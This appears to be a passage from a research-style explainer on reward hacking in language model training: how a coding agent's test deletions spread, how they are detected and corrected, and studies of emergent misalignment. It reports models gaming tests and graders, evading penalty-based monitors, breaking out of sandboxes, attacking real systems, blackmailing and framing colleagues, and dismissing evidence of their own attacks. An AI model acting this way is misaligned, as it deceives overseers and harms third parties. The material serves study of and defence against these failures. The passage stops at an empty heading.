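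Training makes such gaps more likely over time. By the earlier threshold, if honest attempts succeed 20% of the time, catching 90% of deletions and scoring them 0 is enough to make deletions less frequent. But the 10% that the screen misses may have something in common, such as removing the test through a script. In that case, training discourages ordinary deletions and reinforces scripted ones, so the screen catches a smaller share of the deletions that remain. The number of flags would fall, and without random audits it would look as if the model had mostly stopped deleting tests.

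### Learning from how users respond

People discover some rewarded actions only after release, when they act on a model's work and see the consequences. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI searches for such cases in past ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings allow this use of their data. Judging models identify conversations in which the user's mood worsens, then assess whether ChatGPT's actions could have caused the change. They explain what went wrong and quote the evidence, and a further step groups similar cases.

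In one case, a user asked ChatGPT for an Excel macro to delete selected data, but it was unclear whether they wanted to remove certain cells or entire rows. ChatGPT wrote code that deleted entire rows, without asking which they meant or suggesting a backup. The user ran it and reported that all of their data was gone. A grader that saw only the request and the code could easily have approved the answer, since the mistake became clear only from the user's reply.

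Other cases involved a pattern over several turns. ChatGPT repeatedly promised to work in the background, which it could not do, and the user waited for hours. In another conversation, it ended eight consecutive messages with the same offer instead of taking the obvious next step. Each offer would have been harmless alone, so a grader that scored single replies might never have penalized them.

Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a violation of OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Sampling from these conversations is modestly more efficient than sampling from all of them. If 1 conversation in 1,000 contains a given violation, doubling the rate means reviewers need to read 1,500 conversations instead of 3,000 to be likely to find one. The larger benefit is that users supply information about consequences that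 was not available when the model answered.

How well the method works depends on the judging model. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5 detected problems better than the older o3, which did better than o1, and GPT-5's severity ratings were closer to those of human experts. But the test set contained a higher proportion of bad behaviour than real traffic does, so a larger share of the judges' flags would be false in ordinary use, as in the base-rate example.

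OpenAI uses the user's mood only to choose conversations for inspection, and does not train the model to improve it. That matters because thumbs-up ratings probably contributed to GPT-4o's sycophancy when OpenAI used them as a reward. The search can still miss sycophancy, because users who enjoy flattery have no reason to become upset. Sheahan reports that the judges sometimes found problems that users had apparently not noticed, but the search had selected those conversations because the user's mood changed. It could also miss a test deleted by the coding agent, because the user might not discover the deletion for months and might never mention it to the agent.

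### Calculator hacking

In ChatGPT traffic, OpenAI found a behaviour that appeared with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. The model used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, call this calculator hacking and classify it as a new form of reward hacking. They do not identify the reward that caused it. The cause may have been a grader that gave credit for using the browser without checking what the model had looked up, but this is a guess.

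The OpenAI researchers argue that a test before release would have found the behaviour. Their method, deployment simulation, starts with recent conversations between users and an existing model. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and a judging model then counts how often each kind occurs. After release, the researchers repeat the count on real traffic and compare the results.

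In a retrospective test, the researchers found that the audit would have detected calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 was released. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one fairly common behaviour, which they already knew about.

Predicting its frequency was harder. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, down from 11.0 for GPT-5.2. The measured rate after release was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. By the 3/p rule, a reader would need to check about 176,000 random replies for a 95% chance of seeing a case at the forecast rate, but only about 8,500 at the measured rate. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one.

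Before releasing GPT-5.4, OpenAI checked for what appears to be the same behaviour. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations" among the checks, and OpenAI concluded from the full set that very significant increases in misbehaviour were unlikely. Calculator hacking nevertheless more than tripled from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, though it remained rare.

The forecasts were better for most other behaviours. When a category's real rate changed by at least half between models, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4, however, it was more accurate than assuming no change in only 11 of 20 categories. It is therefore better at warning of large changes than at measuring small ones.

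Another advantage of using real conversations instead of handwritten tests is that a model is less likely to recognize them as tests, which could change its behavior. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell evaluations from ordinary use. It classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of conventional tests as evaluations, but only 5.1% of simulated conversations and 5.4% of real ones.

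Simulating a coding agent is more complicated, because its next action depends on what its tools return. Letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. The researchers instead had another language model imitate the tools, with access to the original conversation, a copy of the code from the right date and records of earlier tool results. A judging model then tried to tell the simulated rollouts from real ones. It mistook the simulated rollout for the real one 49.5% of the time, compared with 11.6% when the imitator had none of this material. (A pure guess would be wrong 50% of the time.)

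### Forecasting behaviour too rare to sample

Even very large samples can miss rare misbehaviour. After GPT-5.4's release, OpenAI audited about 700,000 conversations and found no new kind of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues calculated that this rules out new kinds that occur in more than about 1 in 35,000 replies. At that rate the sample would contain 20 cases on average, and they assumed that the audit would always notice a new behaviour that occurred at least ten times. The 3/p rule needs only three expected cases because it requires just one occurrence. Requiring ten raises the figure to about 16, and allowing for up to ten new kinds at once raises it to 20. If the audit recognized only half of the cases, it could rule out only new kinds that occur in more than about 1 in 17,500 replies.

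A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million. For such cases, Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the conversations where misbehaviour is likely, then correcting for the bias. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* by Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), which they cite, instead estimates the probability that each test prompt would produce a behaviour, without waiting for the behaviour to occur. Jones and colleagues found that the highest probability in a set of prompts rises predictably as the set grows, so they could extrapolate to as many as a thousand times more prompts than they had tested.

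As a simplified example, suppose the most dangerous of 100 prompts has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of producing the behaviour, the most dangerous of 1,000 prompts has a 1 in 100,000 chance, and the most dangerous of 10,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. If the pattern continues, the most dangerous of a million prompts has a 1 in 100 chance. Testers could use this trend to anticipate the behaviour even though none of the tested prompts was likely to produce it even once.

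Such a forecast requires the developer to name the behaviour in advance, and it holds only if later prompts resemble the tested ones. For the coding agent, a developer could measure the probability that the policy assigns to a command that deletes a test just after a failed repair, even in rollouts where the agent does something else. The agent can also remove a test through a script or a change to the settings, and the developer would have to estimate each of those probabilities separately.

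## Correcting the reward and the model once an error is found

If the developer of the coding agent discovers the deletions halfway through training, the agent has already learned from every deletion that the grader rewarded, and someone may have saved its rollouts as training data for another model. Repairing the grader undoes neither, so the developer also has to decide whether to stop the run, what to do with the affected rollouts, whether to penalize deletions, whether to go back to an earlier copy of the model, and which data to clean.

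### Stopping or continuing the run

How urgently a developer must respond depends partly on how common the action already is. Under the natural gradient, with ηD at 0.05 as before, another 20 training steps multiply the odds of a deletion by about 2.7. If deletions occur in 0.1% of rollouts, they rise to 0.27%, but if they occur in 20%, they rise to 40%. A developer can therefore usually investigate a rare action while training continues, provided that no single occurrence can do serious harm. Stopping training leaves expensive computers idle, and that time is wasted if the alarm is false. Suspending only the tasks where the action increases the reward is cheaper, but the developer has to know which tasks those are.

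In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some training after their models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company stopped training unreleased models in its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (the tasks, tools and graders on which a model trains) for several weeks. During the pause, it built a classifier to detect attempts to break out of an environment. By 31 August most of the training had resumed, but some environments still needed a manual review or a better classifier.

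OpenAI's pause was broader. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks while it secured its research environments and expanded monitoring. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer to gather evidence from smaller runs that the model was aligned. OpenAI itself said that many other workloads involving its Astra models would stay paused until it had moved them to more secure systems, starting with safety research. Nolan (2026), writing in Fortune, linked both pauses to attacks by rogue agents. So the main concern was what the models might do during training, and faulty rewards were only one suspected cause.

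A developer can also decide in advance what will stop a process. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI halts a flagged process unless its teams can confirm within 30 minutes that the security alert is false. This rule prevents an alert from sitting unread while training continues. It would not suit the screen described earlier, because most of that screen's flags were false alarms. Reviewers can also wrongly dismiss an alert before the deadline. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about training environments as false positives, which left faulty environments in use for longer.

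### Repairing the grader

Repairing the grader removes the cause, so it is necessary whether or not the run stops. Restoring the original tests before grading would give the coding agent a reward of 0 for deleting the failing test. But the agent may take much longer to unlearn the habit than it took to learn it. If honest attempts succeed 20% of the time, a deletion used to earn 0.8 more on average than an honest attempt and now earns 0.2 less. Under the natural gradient, deletions took about 138 steps to grow from 0.1% to 50% of attempts, and would take about 550 to fall back to 0.1%.

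On a task that the agent can't solve honestly, the repaired grader gives every rollout a 0, so training doesn't discourage deletions there. The developer needs either tasks that the agent can sometimes solve or an explicit penalty for deletions.

Correcting the grader will make the run look worse. If half of all rollouts contain deletions that the old grader rewarded, and the agent fixes 20% of bugs in the rest, the average reward falls from 0.6 to 0.1 when the new grader takes over, even though the agent is fixing as many bugs as before. A developer who judges the correction by the reward curve might reverse it.

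A fault found in one environment may exist in others. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than its systems could vet them. In April, it froze all changes to them for about a month, rebuilt its review process and asked the environments' owners to test and fix them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use, for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks, and reinstated the flagged ones only after they were repaired. Some faulty environments still got through. Developers can also turn a failure into a permanent test. For example, OpenAI built new evaluations from the mistakes of its long-running model before restoring limited access to it.

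### Relabelling, discarding or penalizing rollouts

Relabelling a rollout helps only if the rollout is still waiting for an update or the developer has stored it for later use. It doesn't reverse past updates. The developer can correct the reward to 0, discard the rollout or give it a negative reward. The earlier formula for the reward gap, D = (1 − d)g − dP, shows how these choices differ. A discarded rollout has no direct effect on the policy, so P is 0. The table gives D for a rare deletion when honest attempts succeed 20% of the time.

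| Treatment of a caught deletion | Half of deletions caught | 90% of deletions caught |
|---|---|---|
| keep the reward of 1 | +0.80 | +0.80 |
| discard the rollout | +0.40 | +0.08 |
| correct the reward to 0 | +0.30 | −0.10 |
| give a reward of −1 | −0.20 | −1.00 |

Discarding flagged rollouts slows the spread of deletions but doesn't reverse it, because uncaught deletions still earn a reward. However, if a flag is wrong, the developer loses only the information in one rollout, whereas mistakenly giving an honest repair a −1 trains the model against good work. Discarding is therefore the more natural choice when the label is uncertain, or when the rollouts are examples for another model to imitate.

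Penalties work best with an exact check, such as a comparison of the test files. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) tested less exact checks by training Qwen3-4B on programming problems that the model could pass by overwriting the function that runs the tests. Wong and colleagues penalized any answer flagged by a judging model or by a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. In most runs, the model still learned to overwrite the function. Simulated monitors that were right only 70% or 90% of the time, but made their errors at random, did as well or better. Penalties based on a monitor can also teach a model to conceal an action instead of giving it up. Wong and colleagues found that the interventions that affected training most suppressed more hacking but also led to evasion more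 often.

### Returning to an earlier checkpoint

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's parameters. Going back to one removes everything the model has learned since it was saved, including side effects of the wrong reward that nobody has noticed. It also removes useful learning, so the developer has to pay to repeat that part of the training.

In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of Claude Mythos Preview's training because the model had picked up two unwanted habits. It had begun to write notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, after training in environments where the prompt did mention one. It also added excessive disclaimers and caveats to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic changed the environments and resumed from a checkpoint that predated the behaviour. If it had resumed without changing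 the environments, the model would probably have learned the same habits again.

The developer has to return to a checkpoint from before the action became noticeable. Suppose deletions have reached 5% of rollouts when someone spots them. At the growth rate used above, the rate was 1% only 33 steps earlier, still ten times the original 0.1%. Returning to 0.1% means going back another 46 steps. To choose a checkpoint, the developer can sample rollouts from several candidates and count the deletions. By the 3/p rule, confirming that a checkpoint's rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 rollouts with no deletions.

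### Cleaning the data that the model has produced

Going back to an earlier checkpoint doesn't help if the affected rollouts are reused as training examples. Some models in Countdown-Code began to cheat after learning to imitate data that contained a small share of such examples. A developer who keeps only successful rollouts also keeps the wrongly rewarded ones, and so has to rescore the stored data with the repaired grader.

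Affected work can also influence models that never train on it. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained models to cheat on programming tasks, then gave samples of those models' code to other models as reference material for different tasks. One trick was a settings file that made the testing program report failures as passes. With ten samples, Claude Opus 4.7 used a trick in 84.9% of its submissions and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 76.5%, but GPT-5.5 in only 0.4%. On hard tasks, the tricks sometimes kept passing between models after the model that introduced them was gone. The developer should therefore also remove the tricks from shared code and notes that other agents read. In the study, reviewing code before delivery reduced the number of tricks, although separate reviewing agents sometimes rejected genuine solutions.

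Cleaning training data requires a good description of what to remove. A stylistic habit is harder to define than a deleted test, as OpenAI found when it tried to remove mentions of goblins from its data.

### How OpenAI traced the goblins

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation, and OpenAI began to check for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few of the model's answers asked OpenAI to include those words in the check. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases didn't look alarming at the time, and a single goblin metaphor in an answer was harmless.

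The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at where the words appeared. At the time, ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one option, "Nerdy", instructed the model to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". On average, a Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions as other responses did. If the increase had come from an internet trend, the mentions would have been spread more evenly.

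The instruction to be playful explained part of this, but OpenAI also suspected the training. It used Codex, its coding agent, to help compare the rewards of reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with those of outputs for the same task that contained neither word. This comparison measures the reward gap, D. The reward that stood out was one OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality, which gave higher scores to outputs with either word in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

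Comparing outputs on the same task rules out the possibility that some tasks tend to produce both the word "goblin" and high scores. The grader may still be rewarding something that tends to accompany the word, such as playfulness, rather than the word itself. A developer could check by replacing the word in an answer, leaving everything else unchanged, and scoring the answer again. Training reinforces whatever is in the high-scoring answers, so the distinction makes little difference to what the policy learns.

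The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instruction, but OpenAI found that mentions of goblins rose during training by nearly the same proportion with the instruction as without it. Developers also often use a model's own outputs as examples for later fine-tuning, so a verbal habit that becomes common in rollouts can end up in those examples and become more common still. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5.

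OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured mentions of the creatures, and filtered the training data. The filter had to cover more than two words, because the model was also overusing raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. But deleting every mention of an animal would have removed too much, since most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

Goblins became less common in GPT-5.4's answers after OpenAI removed the Nerdy option, but this only eliminated the setting in which they were most common and did not change the model's parameters. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had a Nerdy option. OpenAI's staff noticed this as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, and the company added an instruction to suppress the mentions. Such an instruction is quick and easy to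 add, but it works only while it is present, and OpenAI published a command that lets Codex users remove it.

The investigation succeeded partly because the habit had an obvious marker that a program could count. After the security incidents of 2026, Anthropic tried to find out why Claude Mythos 5 had dismissed evidence that it was attacking real systems. It found examples of this biased reasoning in reinforcement learning transcripts, but they did not become more common during training, and it could not identify a single root cause. Adding more training environments designed to teach aligned behaviour still reduced biased reasoning in a separate test, so a developer can sometimes weaken a behaviour without knowing which reward produced it.

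### Wider effects of a missed error

Mentions of goblins spread from one style of conversation to others. Several experiments suggest that rewarded cheating can also change a model's behavior in situations unrelated to the original task, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic studied reward hacking in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, using coding environments that a model could pass without solving the problem. The model could end the program with a success signal before the tests ran, return an object that counts as equal to anything, or add a file that changes the test report. It learned about these tricks either from hints in its instructions or from synthetic documents in its earlier training. The researchers then trained the model with reinforcement learning and tested its behaviour on unrelated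 tasks. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), models that learned to cheat also pretended to be aligned, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals.

Jose and Stastny reproduced the main result with an open model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They trained it for 24 steps on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, and hinted at the available tricks. They combined ten measures of misalignment into one score. In one test, the model could blackmail someone to stop the company from installing a system that would detect misalignment. In another, it could frame a human colleague to expand its own role. Misalignment rose as the model learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to. Models trained on versions of the problems without loopholes were also less misaligned.

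Another replication, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), had mixed results. It used two Olmo models and two GPT-OSS models, with 7 to 120 billion parameters, trained on programming competition problems. When the instructions described ways to cheat but told the models not to use them, all four still learned to cheat in most set-ups. The most misaligned of these runs misbehaved in 4.0% to 6.4% of tests on average. When the Olmo models had learned the tricks from synthetic documents, the averages were 5.7% to 12.8%, and one run framed its colleague in 65% of trials. But the rates were not consistently high across models and tests. GPT-OSS-120B's rate increased little when only the instructions described the tricks, and it decreased significantly when the instructions were combined with the documents.

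Part of the difference may come from the scoring. Golechha and colleagues counted only clear cases such as evil intent or deliberate harm, because the original tests had sometimes classified a small model's confusion as misalignment. Some of the document-trained models were also more misaligned before any reinforcement learning, so not all of their bad behaviour came from rewarded cheating. The effect seems real, but its size varies a great deal between models and set-ups.

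Anthropic has since trained a much larger, Opus-class model on 80 real environments that its monitoring or reviews had found to be hackable. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox, attacked third-party systems, tampered with its own reward and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on making biological weapons. The model misbehaved less before this training. This is stronger evidence about large models than the experiments on small ones, but cheating was possible throughout the training, so it does not show that 160 rewarded deletions in 160,000 rollouts would have any such effect.

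One explanation is that a model has learned from human writing to associate cheating with bad character, so reinforcing cheating also reinforces bad character. Jose and Stastny tested whether such an association can affect what a model learns. They trained Llama on documents claiming that models that cheat prefer consequentialist ethics, which judges actions by their results. After the model then learned to cheat, it gave consequentialist answers much more often. Without the documents, learning to cheat made no meaningful difference to those answers. If the explanation is right, rewarding an accidental deletion should harm the model's other behavior less than rewarding a deliberate one, because an accident involves no reasoning about cheating. These experiments did not compare the two cases.

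### Permitting the action by instruction

In inoculation prompting, the developer tells the model during training that a trick, such as deleting a test, is acceptable, then removes that permission before release. A model rewarded for deleting a test against its instructions is learning to disobey, but if the instructions allow deletion, the same reward reinforces something the model was permitted to do. In Jose and Stastny's summary, inoculation prompting was the most reliable of the remedies that MacDiarmid and colleagues tested against wider misalignment.

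It also worked in Jose and Stastny's own experiment, where the instruction said that cheating counted as aligned behaviour in this case. The model still learned to cheat, but its misalignment score was close to that of models that never did. The permission had to be present during reinforcement learning, however. When the researchers instead trained the model beforehand on about 56,000 documents that portrayed cheating as a useful way to find bugs, it expressed that opinion even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had not seen the documents (individual runs scored 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36). A model's stated opinion of an action is therefore poor evidence of how it will generalize from being rewarded for that action.

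Golechha and colleagues found no clear benefit. They trained Olmo-7B with six instructions, which ranged from asking it to cheat to forbidding it. The model learned to cheat under all of them, soonest when asked to. On the two tests that showed the most misalignment, misalignment was most frequent when the instruction permitted cheating. The study used one small model and one run per instruction, so it is weaker evidence than Jose and Stastny's five runs per condition, but it shows that developers can't assume the benefit.

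A more basic drawback of permission is that it doesn't correct the reward. A coding agent with permission to delete tests would still learn to delete them, probably faster, and would get less practice at repairing bugs. Removing the permission after training is meant to stop the behaviour, but in reinforcement learning this has only partly worked. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a study of how fine-tuned behaviour depends on context, tested models under four sets of instructions. After training with permission, the models still cheated on 23.3% to 45.1% of coding tasks, with wide margins of error. After ordinary training, they cheated on 49.8% under the instructions used in training.

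Users may also be able to restore the permission by typing the training instruction. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) trained models on harmful advice with an instruction that asked for it, using a version of the method that also includes clean examples. When a user later typed that instruction, 12 to 32% of the answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. Replacing the English instruction with an invented token that users can't type lowered the rate to at most 8%. The token worked for reward hacking but failed for flattery and harassment. It hides the behaviour without removing it, and an attacker with access to the model's parameters could partly recover the behaviour in two of three models. The models learned by imitating examples, so these results are only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning.

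Hu and colleagues found that forbidding the trick delayed and reduced cheating but did not prevent it, and Golechha and colleagues' models learned to cheat despite a prohibition. As long as the grader rewards the action, training still reinforces it. Another method, which Africa and Holmes attribute to Azarbal and colleagues, generates the rollouts under a prohibition and then trains on them as if the trick had been allowed. It is meant to avoid encouraging the trick while still limiting what the model learns from it.

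Penalties and permission suit different errors. A developer who can reliably detect test deletions should repair the grader and penalize them, because an agent permitted to delete tests would practise that instead of the intended skill. Permission needs no detector, so it can cover tricks that nobody has found yet. According to Africa and Holmes, Anthropic has used it this way in Claude Mythos Preview, as a backup against misaligned generalization. Using both for the same action would be confusing, since the model would lose reward for doing what its instructions allow.

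### Testing whether a model seeks its grader's approval

After a correction, an agent may stop deleting tests because it no longer tends to delete them, or because it has learned that this grader now penalizes deletion. Both kinds of agent behave identically during training, but the second may delete tests again when it believes nobody is checking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, introduced a way to measure how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards.

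They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on opposite sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of writing a loop in Python, while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. In the other set, the preferences are reversed. Both copies then write code, and the researchers compare how often each uses comprehensions:

grader gap = rate when the grader prefers comprehensions − rate when the leadership prefers them

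If the first copy uses comprehensions in 90% of its programs and the second in 20%, the gap is 70 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that follows the leadership has a negative gap. The two authorities need opposite preferences, because a model told only about the grader's preference might treat it as one that everyone shares.

The researchers applied the test to several checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow from early to late checkpoints, while differences between other authorities stayed near zero. The result extended beyond coding style to a test in which the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish the task. What the model believed the grader rewarded had much more effect on whether it kept its promise at the late checkpoint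 than at the early one.

The researchers checked the method on models whose tendencies they already knew. A version of GPT-OSS-120B that Redwood Research had trained to cheat had a grader gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. The gap changed far less for a version of Kimi K2.5 that had learned cheating less thoroughly. When the researchers trained each model to please users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership, the test on short Python tasks identified the right authority every time.

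An agent can cheat without seeking approval, for example by deleting tests out of a narrow habit with no idea what a grader rewards, and an approval-seeking agent may behave perfectly under a good grader. Højmark and colleagues warn that penalizing an approval-seeking model may change only its beliefs about what earns a reward. A developer could run the grader-gap test on checkpoints from before and after a penalty. If deletions have disappeared but the gap has grown, the agent may have learned more about the grader than about not deleting tests.

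## How far human checking can be stretched

Labelling comparisons, confirming flags and auditing unflagged rollouts all take people's time. At 10 minutes a rollout, reading all 160,000 of the coding agent's rollouts would take about 26,700 hours, a year's work for about 15 people. Reading a random sample of 3,000, which is enough for a 95% chance of seeing at least one deletion, would take 500 hours. Reading the 1,742 that the automated screen flagged would take about 290 hours.

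### Longer rollouts and rarer actions

Ten minutes may be too little. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), experienced contractors reviewed short answers containing Python code, and the median review took about 50 minutes. The table shows how the budget changes at that speed and when deletions are ten times rarer.

| Rollouts to read | Number | Hours at 10 minutes | Hours at 50 minutes |
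|---|---|---|---|
| all | 160,000 | 26,700 | 133,000 |
| random sample, deletions in 1 of 1,000 | 3,000 | 500 | 2,500 |
| random sample, deletions in 1 of 10,000 | 30,000 | 5,000 | 25,000 |
| flagged, deletions in 1 of 1,000 | 1,742 | 290 | 1,450 |
| flagged, deletions in 1 of 10,000 | 1,614 | 269 | 1,350 |

The number of flags hardly falls when deletions become rarer, because most flags were false alarms. But the flagged rollouts include 14 deletions instead of 144, so at 10 minutes a rollout, finding each deletion takes about 19 hours of reading instead of 2. Reading rollouts at random takes 167 hours per deletion at the higher deletion rate and 1,667 at the lower one. The screen therefore saves a similar proportion of the work at both rates, but finding each deletion still takes roughly ten times as long at the lower rate.

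Studies of professional code review suggest that AI-written work takes more effort to check, but none measures reading time directly. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed a company that had set its developers a "2x" target. After adjusting for author, month and size of change, the researchers found that AI-written changes took about 20% longer than others to go from first human review to acceptance. That period includes waiting as well as reading. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code. If reading time grew by 20%, the 500-hour sample would take 600 hours.

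The company kept up by letting some work bypass human reviewers, partly through AI review and automatic approval, rather than by reviewing faster. A developer short of reviewers could do the same with training rollouts, but training would then reward any rollout that was automatically approved by mistake.

### Blocking every catastrophic action

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried a much more demanding kind of supervision, in which a person checks every action before it happens. Two of the researchers oversaw agents learning three Atari games, slowed down so that a person could react. When an agent was about to do something the researchers had defined as catastrophic, the overseer substituted a safe action and the agent received a penalty. The catastrophes were moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers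 in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner.

After about 4.5 hours, a neural network called the Blocker took over from the person. It had learned from the record of which actions they had blocked. The researchers set it to block anything even slightly suspicious, accepting some unnecessary interventions to avoid missing a catastrophe. The games then ran at normal speed for 12 to 24 hours.

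In Pong and Space Invaders, the agents caused no catastrophes and still learned to play well. Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. The Pong Blocker also worked on agents it had not trained with, including one that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone.

Road Runner was harder. An agent can repeat part of the first level by dying at the right moment, and it earns more points there than on the second level. An early Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another, which was to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker's training data presumably contained few examples like this, and the death rate rose almost to its level without oversight.

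The researchers then looked through the Blocker's 20,000 training frames and spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels. Without oversight, the agent died at a rate of 0.005 per frame. The original Blocker reduced this to 0.002, and the retrained Blocker reduced it by a further 95%, to 0.0001, but the agent still died on the first level.

Penalties without blocking did not stop catastrophes in any of the games. Even after an agent mastered Pong, its probability of taking a catastrophic action kept moving between about one in a billion and three in ten. The network was apparently forgetting what it had learned about actions it no longer took, so the Blocker had to stay on throughout training.

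Saunders and colleagues estimated the human time needed to train a Blocker with a simple formula:

human time = time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, collecting 120 examples of attempted catastrophes took about 4.4 hours of human time (0.8 seconds per observation × 166 observations per catastrophe × 120 catastrophes). The agent attempted catastrophes often because it was a beginner. Once it had learned to avoid them, it attempted only about one every 100,000 observations, so collecting the same number of examples would have taken 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every dangerous ledge, the researchers estimated at least a year. They concluded that their method would not scale to more complex environments without new techniques.

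If one in 1,000 of the coding agent's rollouts contains a deletion and each rollout takes 10 minutes to check, people would need 20,000 hours to find 120 examples. Saunders and colleagues suggest seeking out catastrophes instead of waiting for them. If the developer plants deletions in half of the rollouts that people label, they can collect 120 examples in 40 hours. However, planted examples cover only the kinds of deletion that the developer has thought of, and the Road Runner agent found a kind of unwanted action that its overseers had not thought of.

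Later work in robotics also automates the decision to intervene. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a learned agent decides when to take over from a robot's policy, what to do instead and when to return control. A person can still step in as a backup.

### Many cheap labels or a few good ones

A developer with a fixed number of hours can collect many quick labels or fewer careful ones. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied this choice on questions with two possible answers. They priced an accurate label at 1 unit and a weak label, produced by a small language model, at 0.1. They then trained Llama-3-8B on the weak labels first and the accurate ones second, trying different mixtures for each budget.

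| Budget | Best share of weak labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | 100% | 70% |
| 257 | 90% | 77% |
| 1,025 | 30% | 82% |
| 4,097 | none | 87% |

With a small budget, the model is still learning from weak labels when the money runs out, so buying accurate ones would be wasteful. With a medium budget, additional weak labels eventually stop helping much, and accurate labels become worth their higher price. With a large budget, the developer can afford enough accurate labels to do without weak ones.

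Suppose a careful review of one of the coding agent's repairs takes 50 minutes and a quick one takes 5, and the developer wants to train a reward model to recognize good repairs. In 214 hours, reviewers could complete 257 careful reviews or 2,570 quick ones. If the best mixture in the table also applied here, they would spend 101 hours on about 1,220 quick reviews, which would supply nine-tenths of the labels, and 113 hours on 135 careful ones.

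The best mixture of labels depends on the model. Mallen and Belrose found that 256 accurate labels were enough to bring out most of a 70-billion-parameter Llama's ability on a set of exam questions, while even 1,024 did not reliably do so for the 8-billion-parameter version. Developers training larger models may therefore benefit from switching to accurate labels at a smaller budget.

These results don't apply directly to rare actions, because the tests contained equal numbers of each answer. A random 1,355 of the coding agent's rollouts would contain only one or two deletions. Whether quick reading helps find deletions depends on what quick readers miss. Suppose careful readers notice 95% of deletions and quick readers notice half. In 500 hours, careful readers get through 600 rollouts and find 0.6 deletions on average, while quick readers get through 6,000 and find 3. But quick readers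 who look only at the finished code will miss every deletion that is visible only in the commands, however many rollouts they read.

Other methods reserve expert labels for the items that are difficult for models. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (2025) applies this to judging media bias in articles. Using GPT alone saved about 14% of the expert labels and using Claude alone saved 8%, but choosing between the two models for each article saved about 42%. The resulting labels were wrong 4.6% of the time. That may be good enough for media bias, but, as with human labellers, an overall error rate is weak evidence of accuracy on rare deletions.

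### Critique models

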